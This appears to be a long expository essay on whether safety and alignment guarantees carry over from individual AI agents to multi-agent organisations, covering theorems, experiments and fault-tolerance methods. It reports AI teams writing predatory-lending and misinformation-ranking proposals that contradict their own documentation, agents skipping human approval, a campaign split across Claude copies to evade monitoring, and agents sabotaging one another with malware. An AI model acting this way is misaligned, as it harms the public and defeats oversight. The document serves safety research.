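One agent knows the passwords of the controllers that open circuit breakers, and another has a network connection to those controllers. Neither can open a breaker without the other, but together they could black out a city.

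Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. A system has a set of capabilities, and a list of rules states which capabilities together unlock which others. Write cl(A) for everything a system can reach from the set A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. For the proof, let u₁ be the passwords, u₂ the connection and f the forbidden ability to open breakers, with a single rule that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. Then

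cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

This happens only because the rule requires both capabilities. If every rule had only one precondition, two agents could reach nothing together that one of them couldn't reach alone, so safe agents would always form a safe team.

Spera also gives a criterion for larger teams. A set of capabilities is minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. A team of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its members' pooled capabilities include some minimal unsafe set. A complete list of these sets can have up to 155 million entries for only 30 capabilities. But the company can check a particular team by pooling its members' capabilities and applying the rules, which takes time proportional to the length of the rule list. Writing the list is the hard part, because a dangerous combination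 that nobody has thought of won't be on it.

Spera analysed 900 records of AI systems using several tools, drawn from two public benchmarks, to find out how common joint dependencies are. In 42.6% of the records, some step needed two or more earlier capabilities at once. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs a customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. The figure therefore shows that the structure behind the theorem is common, not that 42.6% of such systems are dangerous. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and Spera had not yet finished a planned replication on two other benchmarks.

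Spera has a provisional patent on the paper's methods and works for a company that sells AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He acknowledges that the failure is "not a new mathematical observation", since security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. His main theorem is correct, but two of the others are not. One implies that a capability never unlocks more when added later than it would have earlier. But in the example above, u₂ adds one capability on its own and two once u₁ is present. The other implies that no fast method can recognise a minimal unsafe set unless P = NP. But applying the rules to the whole set, and then again with each member left out in turn, is a fast way to do it.

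Attackers already exploit this kind of gap. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other copies of Claude (Anderson, 2026, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern because each task looked acceptable.

### A secret that leaks through a connection

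Confidentiality can fail in a similar way. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough described two systems that each keep information confidential on their own but leak it when connected.

Each system receives secret messages and sends out an unpredictable number of secret messages. At some point it stops counting and publicly announces whether the total number of messages received and sent is odd or even. An observer who hears "odd" learns nothing about how many messages came in, because for any number received, some number sent would make the total odd.

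If the two systems are connected so that each one's outgoing messages go to the other, and both stop counting at the same moment, then both count every message that passes between them. If seven messages pass and none arrives from outside, both systems announce "odd". If a secret message also reaches the first system from outside, that system counts eight and announces "even", while the second still announces "odd". Anyone who hears two different announcements knows that a secret message has arrived.

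The outgoing messages hide the secret as long as only one system counts them. When both systems count them, an observer can compare the announcements, cancel out the messages, and learn the secret. This happens even though neither system has a bug and both confidentiality proofs are correct.

McCullough also defined a stricter form of confidentiality, which he called restrictiveness, and proved that connecting systems that have it produces a system that also has it. Whether confidentiality is compositional therefore depends on the definition. This matters for AI organisations because their members constantly exchange messages, and the result holds however intelligent the members are.

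### Consistent agents, inconsistent majority

An organisation also has to combine its members' judgements, and majority voting can turn consistent views into an inconsistent one. Suppose three agents agree that the company should repair a line tonight if, and only if, the line is damaged and a crew is free. They disagree about the facts:

| | Is the line damaged? | Is a crew free? | Repair tonight? |
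|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent with one another, but the majority's answers are not. The group holds that the line is damaged and that a crew is free, yet it rejects the repair that follows from these two facts.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered a group that must judge two independent statements and a third that combines them, as in the example. No procedure can always give such a group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any consistent views the members may hold, treats all members equally, and decides every statement by the same method.

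A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. It could vote only on the two facts and deduce from them whether to make the repair, which would then go ahead even though two of the three agents oppose it. Or it could vote only on the repair and reject it. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore decides the outcome, so a single misaligned coordinator could steer a group of honest agents.

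Adding agents can make this conflict more likely. If each agent is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views about the facts, the conflict arises in 6 of 64 cases with three agents, or about 9%. As the number of agents increases, the probability approaches 25%. Copies of one model would probably agree much more often than this assumption implies, but if they always agreed, the company would gain nothing by asking more than one.

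Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether a combined agent can benefit all its members. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, and assume that it values more probable outcomes more highly. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

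With only two outcomes, no combination of the members' probabilities of the kind studied benefits one member without harming another. The same is true for any number of outcomes if the group averages its members' probabilities. With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit if the group instead raises each member's probabilities to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiplies them together for each outcome, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

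For example, suppose two agents each give 70% to the same favourite outcome. Each gives 29.9% to its own second choice and 0.1% to the other's. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights raises the shared favourite to about 95% and leaves about 2.4% for each second choice. Each agent's expected welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53, mainly because the other agent has almost ruled out an alternative to the outcome they both prefer.

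These theorems are about whether members are satisfied by their own standards. A group of misaligned agents could be satisfied with the result, so the theorems are more relevant to whether an AI organisation would hold together than to whether it would serve people.

### Agents that wait for permission, until they work together

Corrigibility is more directly relevant, since it is supposed to protect people when everything else has gone wrong. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies groups of agents. Like Nayebi's agents, each can act at once, wait for approval or shut down. An agent does not know how much its action is worth to the human, and it waits if it expects the human's decision to improve the result.

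If the agent believes the human never makes mistakes, it is always willing to wait. To allow for mistakes, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the human approves an action of value u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. If the agent's estimate of the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that it is willing to wait exactly when

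|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Suppose two grid agents each propose a repair with μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1. The limit is 2, so each agent waits if the other is switched off. If the value of making both repairs is the sum of their separate values, neither agent's decision depends on what the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, a group of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible.

But suppose the repairs complement each other, so that doing both adds an extra 3. If one agent goes ahead, the other's repair is worth 4 on average, which is above the limit of 2. So if each agent expects the other to act, both prefer to act without permission rather than wait. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because they found that group corrigibility can break down under several other ways of combining the values.

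In this example, the agents stop asking for permission because teamwork is valuable, which is also the main reason to build an organisation of agents. Greater ability makes the problem worse here. If better knowledge halves σ, the limit falls from 2 to 0.5, and even a single agent with μ = 1 no longer waits. The model shows that testing each agent's willingness to wait separately is not enough, although it doesn't show that real agents make such calculations.

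### The AI organisations experiment

Theorems like these show that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, used five models and 12 tasks, each designed to create a conflict between a business goal and ethics.

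Ten tasks set in a simulated consultancy were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies for offences such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the team's roles, and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal. Seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, using principles adapted from Claude's constitution, for ethics.

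In one task, a bank wants to raise its profits from consumer loans by 25%. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities who pay late fees and keep refinancing. In one run, a single agent refused to target these customers and proposed financial education and fairer loans instead, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and offering refinancing to customers who were about to pay off their loans. It also recommended keeping documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

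Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams running the same model. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and refusals received almost full marks. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about growing a social media app, for example, single agents that did the work averaged 6.53, while teams averaged 3.41.

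Because AI graders might prefer cautious wording, Shen and colleagues also asked paid online workers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The workers did not know whether a single agent or a team had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how much raters would have disagreed, but the gap is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the AI graders.

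The other two were software tasks, so Shen and colleagues could measure the results by running the code. One was to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. On average, Opus 4.1 teams did better than single agents on each task's business goal, but they recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis. Their ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about 0.14 and 0.15 lower, respectively.

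One team of agents produced a news list in which 88% of the top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The team promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but its code ranked articles higher for being misleading. Different agents had written the documentation and the code. The mismatch looks more like a bug than a decision to put profit first, though the system violates its specification either way.

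### Why the teams did worse

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and identified three likely causes. The first is that dividing up the work hid the overall problem from most agents. An agent that worked only on financial projections had little reason to ask whether the bank should be making such loans. Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised a related objection to Christiano's amplification, which also divides a question among many assistants.

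Second, objections got lost. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those that had cooperated. Refusing may only remove an agent from a team's discussion, whereas it would end the project if the agent were working alone.

Finally, agents tended to help one another. When one agent suggested something unethical, the others often added a warning or a plan for legal compliance rather than rejecting it, and the suggestion stayed in the proposal. Human organisations have similar problems.

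Having agents check each other's work did not reliably help. In the software teams, another agent had to approve each piece of code, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it without comparing it with their own work. One agent had written a fairly balanced method for ranking news, yet it approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues also state that simple review steps failed to close the gap between teams and single agents, but give no figures.

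The choice of model made a large difference. On the consultancy tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.48 lower on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later, the gap was less than 0.05, and the teams' advantage on business fell from 0.55 to 0.06. The ethics gap also nearly disappeared on the sepsis task, but not on the news task. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the newer model more thoroughly to work safely as an agent.

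Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. With GPT-5-mini, single agents often did better than teams on the business goal because team members failed to send emails in the right format.

The experiment refutes the claim that aligned agents always form an aligned team, but it doesn't show that teams are usually worse. Its tasks were designed to tempt the agents, and all five models date from 2025. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better training of individual agents can remove much of the problem, though a few of its teams still wrote very unethical proposals.

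### How much does the arrangement matter?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the safety of a group of agents depends on who communicates with whom and in what order, rather than on how capable or well aligned the models are. They gave 5,760 invented credit applications to groups of four agents: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the agents considered each application one after another, and the last agent decided. Bajaj and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the agents.

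The order had a large effect, though its exact size is unclear because the paper gives differing figures. Groups approved the fewest applications when the risk manager went first and the most when the data scientist did. With a model of 3 billion parameters, approval rates ranged from 67% to over 95%, a spread of about 28 percentage points, but elsewhere the paper gives a spread of 59 points for small models. For large models it gives both 14 points and more than 21.

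Larger models also corrected each other less. Agents based on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of earlier errors, while those based on models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. In another arrangement, four agents voted independently and a fifth made the final decision. This removed the effect of order, but the group using the smallest model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit.

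These results don't support the strongest version of the argument. A larger model in the voting arrangement still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit, so capability mattered as well as structure. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and others flat or connected at random. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics clearly affected the results, but the structure affected them only slightly.

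The two findings are compatible. When four agents with conflicting priorities speak once each, the first can shape what the others say. In the consultancy, the agents exchanged emails over several rounds and the same role always wrote the proposal, so the order of speaking probably mattered less. A company can't assume that test results from one arrangement apply to another.

### From 16 agents to millions

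None of these experimental teams had more than 16 members, whereas OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, ethics scores were lower for teams than for single agents, but about the same for teams of two, four and eight. With Opus 4.5, scores fell as the team grew from one agent to eight. These results give little basis for predicting what would happen with 10,000 agents, or with agents that could hide what they were doing.

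Testing every combination is also impossible at that scale. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs and 170 quadrillion groups of three. A theorem can cover all combinations at once, as Spera's criterion does, but only if its rules include every way the agents' abilities might combine.

Copies of one model may also share a flaw, as the copied voters did. Suppose 1,000 copies each fail on 1% of days, always the same days. They average ten failures a day, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in a hundred, when redundancy offers little protection. Anderson argues that recent incidents make such correlated failures more plausible. During OpenAI's security tests in 2026, agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face shared methods on a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because others were doing the same. OpenAI had turned off monitoring for these tests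 and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the incident is a poor guide to normal use.

Anderson also describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents shared a codebase but had slightly different instructions, such as translating it into different programming languages. The goals were individually harmless, but they conflicted. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. A proof that every member of an organisation faithfully pursues its assigned goal would not have prevented this, because the agents were fighting over goals that people had given them.

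## Which designs carry guarantees from the parts to the whole?

The two thermostats that overheated a shared room are easy to fix. Suppose each one controls a smaller heater, which adds at most 1 degree a minute, and each thermostat's proof allows for up to 1 degree of heat from other sources. If both heaters come on at 23 °C, the room reaches at most 25 °C. Neither proof depends on the other thermostat's program, so the owner can replace one thermostat without redoing the other's proof, as long as the new one's heater also adds at most 1 degree a minute.

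In an assume-guarantee contract, each component guarantees a certain behaviour, provided that its surroundings behave in a certain way. The designer checks that the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. Contracts work for components that meet their guarantees. If components sometimes fail, designers can add redundancy by having several do the same job and combining their outputs by voting.

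### Promises that depend on each other

Each heater adds at most 1 degree whatever the other does. Often, though, each component can meet its guarantee only if the other does, so arguing that both will looks circular. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) explains when such reasoning is valid, using the example of two programs that repeatedly copy each other's output.

In a power-grid version of their example, agents C and D each control one circuit breaker. Every minute, each agent sets its breaker to the position the other breaker was in a minute earlier. Both breakers start closed. C can guarantee that its breaker never opens, provided that D's never opens, and D can guarantee the same in reverse. Together the agents keep both breakers closed forever, because the first agent to open its breaker would have to copy one that was already open.

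Now suppose each agent promises that its breaker will eventually open if the other's eventually does. Each promise is again true of the agent by itself. But when the agents run together, both breakers stay closed forever, because each agent is waiting for the other.

"Never opens" is a safety property, so any failure happens at a particular moment. "Eventually opens" is a liveness property, and there is no moment at which an agent has definitely broken it. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". The circular argument works for safety properties because one can always ask which agent broke its promise first.

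Even then, the contract "If D's breaker never opens, C's never opens" is too weak. If C opens its breaker in minute 5 for no reason and D copies it in minute 6, C has still satisfied the contract, because D's breaker did open. Abadi and Lamport therefore require each component's promise to hold for at least one step longer than those of its surroundings. If both promises hold at the start, and their holding up to minute n means that they also hold in minute n + 1, then both hold for ever.

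Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* shows that any such rule that never proves a false claim must fail to prove some true ones. Designers therefore have to build systems that the rule applies to, just as they have to write programs that a verifier can handle.

One way to avoid circular reasoning is to put the agents in order and let each rely only on the guarantees of those before it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses this method to build shields, filters that block any action that could break a rule. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets every agent rely on the guarantees of all the others at once, but restricts those guarantees to safety properties. This allows guarantees that help the agents coordinate as well as guarantees that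 they avoid harm.

### Shields for language-model agents

*VACS* (Value-Aligned Compositional Shielding; Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies contracts to panels of four AI agents that answer questions about mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The system converts each agent's reasoning into structured steps, each with an operation, its inputs and a claim. A shield checks every step against formal rules, such as a rule against contradicting an established fact. If a step fails, the shield generates alternatives, discards those that break a rule and picks one of the rest. If none is left, the agent abstains.

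The guarantee for the panel has three conditions:

- Each agent obeys its rules as long as the messages it receives are in order.
- If all the agents obey their rules, their messages are in order.
- If all the agents obey their rules, the panel's conclusions are consistent.

To make these conditions checkable, Zhang and colleagues assume that messages use a shared vocabulary of symbols that a verifier has checked, and that the agents work in synchronised rounds with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The rounds provide the steps required for an argument like Abadi and Lamport's. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that can send messages at any time.

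In the main tests, none of the full system's results were logically inconsistent, compared with 7.8% for a simpler shielding method and 31.7% for majority voting. The full system answered 85.4% of the medical questions correctly, while the best of the simpler methods answered 81.8% correctly. When Zhang and colleagues removed the shields from the mathematics panel, inconsistency rose from 0% to 14.7% but accuracy stayed at 95%, so the shields made the reasoning consistent without making more answers correct.

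A more serious weakness is that each shield enforces only the rules for values to which its agent seems to give enough weight. The system infers from an agent's past behaviour how much weight it gives to each of five values, one of which is safety, and drops the rules for any value below a threshold. In one test, accuracy was highest with a threshold of 0.4, which leaves each agent with at most two of the five rules because the weights add up to 1. An agent that gives little weight to safety would have no safety rule in its shield, although it needs one most.

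Zhang and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, not a complete formal proof. The shields also check only the structured steps, so they can miss a problem if the system misreads what an agent wrote. In tests with hostile inputs, the system rejected or replaced unsafe actions in 96.8% of cases. This is a useful improvement, but a guarantee for those inputs would have to hold in every case.

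### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how a machine can be more reliable than its parts. The designer feeds the same input to three copies of a component and takes the majority output. Let η be the probability that a copy is wrong, and ε the probability that the device that takes the vote makes a mistake. If all errors are independent, the result is wrong with probability

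ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the probability that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If η is 1% and the vote is perfect, that probability is about 0.03%.

But the vote is never perfect, because the voting device is unreliable too. Von Neumann found that repeated voting can control errors only if ε is below 1/6, and his rigorous construction for arbitrary networks required ε below 0.73%. That construction also roughly triples the number of parts for each additional stage of the computation, so 20 stages would multiply the number of parts by about 3.5 billion. He called this impractical and developed a different method, which carries each signal on a bundle of wires and shuffles the wires between stages because their errors must stay independent.

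Independence matters just as much for AI agents. If five agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9⁵ + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 10(0.9³)(0.1²) ≈ 0.991,

or 99.1%. If all five fail on the same cases, the figure stays at 90%, and four of the agents are redundant in the ordinary sense of the word. Suppose instead that half of each agent's errors come from cases that defeat all five, and the rest are independent. The majority is then right 94.9% of the time, and no number of additional agents of this kind could raise that above 95%.

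### How often do different models make the same mistake?

A company might try to make errors independent by using models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this in November 2026 with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

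p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, and 3.25% of the time when ρ is 0.25. The researchers measured a ρ of about 0.25 for the models' answers. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims.

Choosing models from different families helped very little. When the researchers read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its answers, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But same-family pairs shared 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs shared 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The first term of the formula explains much of this, because two inaccurate models often fail together by chance.

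Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72, and separately whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one still passes the test.

For larger groups, correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often all the models fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Any method that selects one of the models' answers, including any vote, can therefore be at most 94.8% accurate on these 330 problems.

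The loss can be much greater when models judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, a panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes and even an unlimited number worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

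Voting did no better in law, where answers are clearer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the correct answer.

Better models will make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

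### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work very well if the steps are easy enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make over a thousand mistakes.

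Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking new agents about the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the probability of completing s steps without an error is

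(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p at 99.9%, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is practically zero for k = 1, about 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. The required k grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total number of model calls grows roughly as s ln s. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and their system made every move correctly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In two runs over 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full run, some steps were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these suggested that an agent had become confused. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

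The method needs steps whose correct answer is well defined, because voting only finds the most popular answer. If p is below one half and the wrong answers agree, voting lowers accuracy. With p at 40% and k at 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) reports this kind of failure in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the model kept making the same mistake on hard steps and extra votes confirmed it.

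Voting can also fail when there are too many right answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives the example of computer code, where correct programs can differ so much in wording that no single version wins. A proposal for a bank's loan business has even more acceptable versions, and people may disagree about which ones are acceptable. If nobody can say which answers are right, p has no definite value and the formula doesn't apply.

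Each step must also pass on everything that later steps need. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that in a million-step task, the loss at each handoff must be at most about one in a million, however good the voting is. If each handoff reduced the chance of success by 0.01%, a million of them would reduce it to about e⁻¹⁰⁰. A short message can hold the position of 20 disks, but not the state of a power grid or a negotiation.

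Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy, so the experiment shows that agents can reliably carry out a known procedure, but not that they can find one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could also have solved the puzzle. Where a program can check each answer, as Lean's kernel checks proofs, one correct answer is enough and the agents don't need to vote.

### Agreement when some members are faulty

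A vote works only if everyone counts the same votes, but a faulty agent may send different votes to different agents. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may behave in any way.

A group of three agents can't tolerate even one faulty agent. Suppose a coordinator tells agents A and B whether to open their breakers, and A and B then compare the orders they received. If the coordinator is honest and says "open", A must open its breaker even if a faulty B claims the order was "close". But if a faulty coordinator says "open" to A and "close" to B, A receives exactly the same messages and again opens its breaker. By the same reasoning, B keeps its breaker closed, so the two honest agents disagree. A fourth agent can break the tie by reporting the order it received. The same limit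 applies to larger groups, because if 3f agents could tolerate f faulty ones, three agents could each simulate f of them and so tolerate one faulty agent, which is impossible.

The bound assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that receivers know who sent them, and that everyone can tell when a message is missing. If signatures cannot be forged, the group can tolerate any number of faulty members, because they can no longer misreport what others said. But honest members must outnumber faulty ones if the group decides by majority vote.

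Without signatures, the grid company's 1,000 agents could therefore tolerate 333 faulty ones. If they are all copies of one model, this protects against broken hardware or a hacker who takes over a few agents, but not against a flaw that all the copies share. All 1,000 agents may then be faulty, and no protocol can help.

The company could survive the failure of a whole model only if each model ran fewer than a third of the agents, which would require at least four models. With 250 copies of each, the group would tolerate one failing model but not two that fail on the same input. Chen's results show that even 67 models sometimes fail together.

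Agreement does not guarantee a good decision. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan because it is hard to do so precisely. They point out that if an input device is faulty, their method can at most ensure that everyone uses the same wrong value.

The proof also assumes that honest members follow the protocol exactly, which language models may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on one of the numbers they started with. No agent was faulty or had any reason to prefer a particular number, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Most failed runs ran out of time. The agents used two small models, and the larger one reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller. Larger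 groups did worse than smaller ones.

A company can avoid this problem by running the agreement protocol in ordinary code and asking the agents only for their answers. The code would still need to be able to compare those answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which designs communication networks to limit the influence of faulty agents, considers only tasks with objectively verifiable answers.

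### From message formats to good intentions

These methods work best for guarantees that ordinary code can enforce. If every agent's messages pass through a filter that rejects the wrong format, no badly formatted message gets through, even with a million agents. Resource limits add up, so 1,000 agents that can each spend at most £100 a day can't spend more than £100,000 a day between them.

Permissions need more care because they can combine. The agent that knows the breakers' passwords must never send them to anyone, and the agent with the network connection must never use them. Code can enforce both rules if the designer thinks to include them. Correctness also carries over from the parts to the whole when a program can check each step, or when voters' errors are independent enough and the right answer is their most likely one.

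Nobody has a mathematical definition of good intentions that code could check, and good behaviour doesn't prove that an agent has them. Voting doesn't help much if the agents are copies of one model with the same bad intentions.

Suppose the company wrote a contract under which each agent has good intentions if all the others do. An organisation in which every agent has bad intentions would satisfy this contract, because no agent's condition is met. Abadi and Lamport's stronger form would rule that out, but the company would have to show that every agent starts with good intentions, and that each agent still has them at the next step if all the others have had them so far. Nobody knows how to show either for today's models.

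## Can human-level judges guarantee superhuman answers?

Suppose the grid company's agents propose a ten-year plan for rebuilding the network. No program can check whether the plan is good, and no engineer could work through all of it. The company might still trust the plan if engineers could check small parts of the reasoning and those checks guaranteed the whole. Amplification and debate are two proposals for doing this. Amplification builds a strong system out of many copies of a human-level one, while debate has two strong systems argue against each other before a human-level judge.

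### Amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training an AI system on difficult questions by combining answers to easier ones. The process has four steps:

1. An assistant, A₀, learns to imitate how a person, H, answers questions.
2. H answers harder questions by splitting them into parts and giving the parts to copies of A₀. This step is amplification. The team is slow and expensive, but it gives better answers than H could alone.
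3. A new assistant, A₁, learns to give the team's answers directly. This step is distillation.
4. H works with copies of A₁, then A₂ learns to imitate that team, and so on.

If H consults two copies each time, A₁ imitates a group of three people, A₂ a group of seven, and A₂₀ a group of about two million.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. It searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network suggested, then trained the network to suggest those moves without searching. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, amplification has no outside score to show whether the answers are getting better.

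Christiano calls the ideal version of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person can ask questions of a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The result is an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. This definition doesn't always determine an answer. If every copy passes its question on unchanged, any answer is consistent with the definition, so each copy must ask only questions that are in some sense simpler than the one it received.

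Nobody knows how much such a tree could achieve. A tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions, contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant guessed that this might be enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Another doubted it, because a day is too short for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

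OpenAI tried amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The researchers already knew how to break these tasks into steps, so the results are little evidence of whether people could break down a ten-year plan.

### Does each round preserve alignment?

The argument that amplification is safe uses induction. A₀ is aligned because it imitates H. If Aₙ is aligned, then the team made up of H and copies of Aₙ is aligned too, because every member is trying to help. If distillation copies the team faithfully, Aₙ₊₁ is also aligned, and the same reasoning applies to every later assistant.

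Distillation is never perfectly faithful, though. Suppose no relevant test can distinguish a new assistant from the team it imitates with an advantage above ε, and H consults k copies. Let eₙ be the corresponding limit for Aₙ and the ideal tree. By the hybrid argument,

eₙ₊₁ ≤ ε + keₙ, so eₙ ≤ ε(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ).

With k = 10 and n = 9, the sum in brackets is 1.1 billion, the number of people in the tree. Keeping the total below 1% requires an ε of about one in 110 billion. Roko's proof has the same difficulty, with people in government instead of people in a tree.

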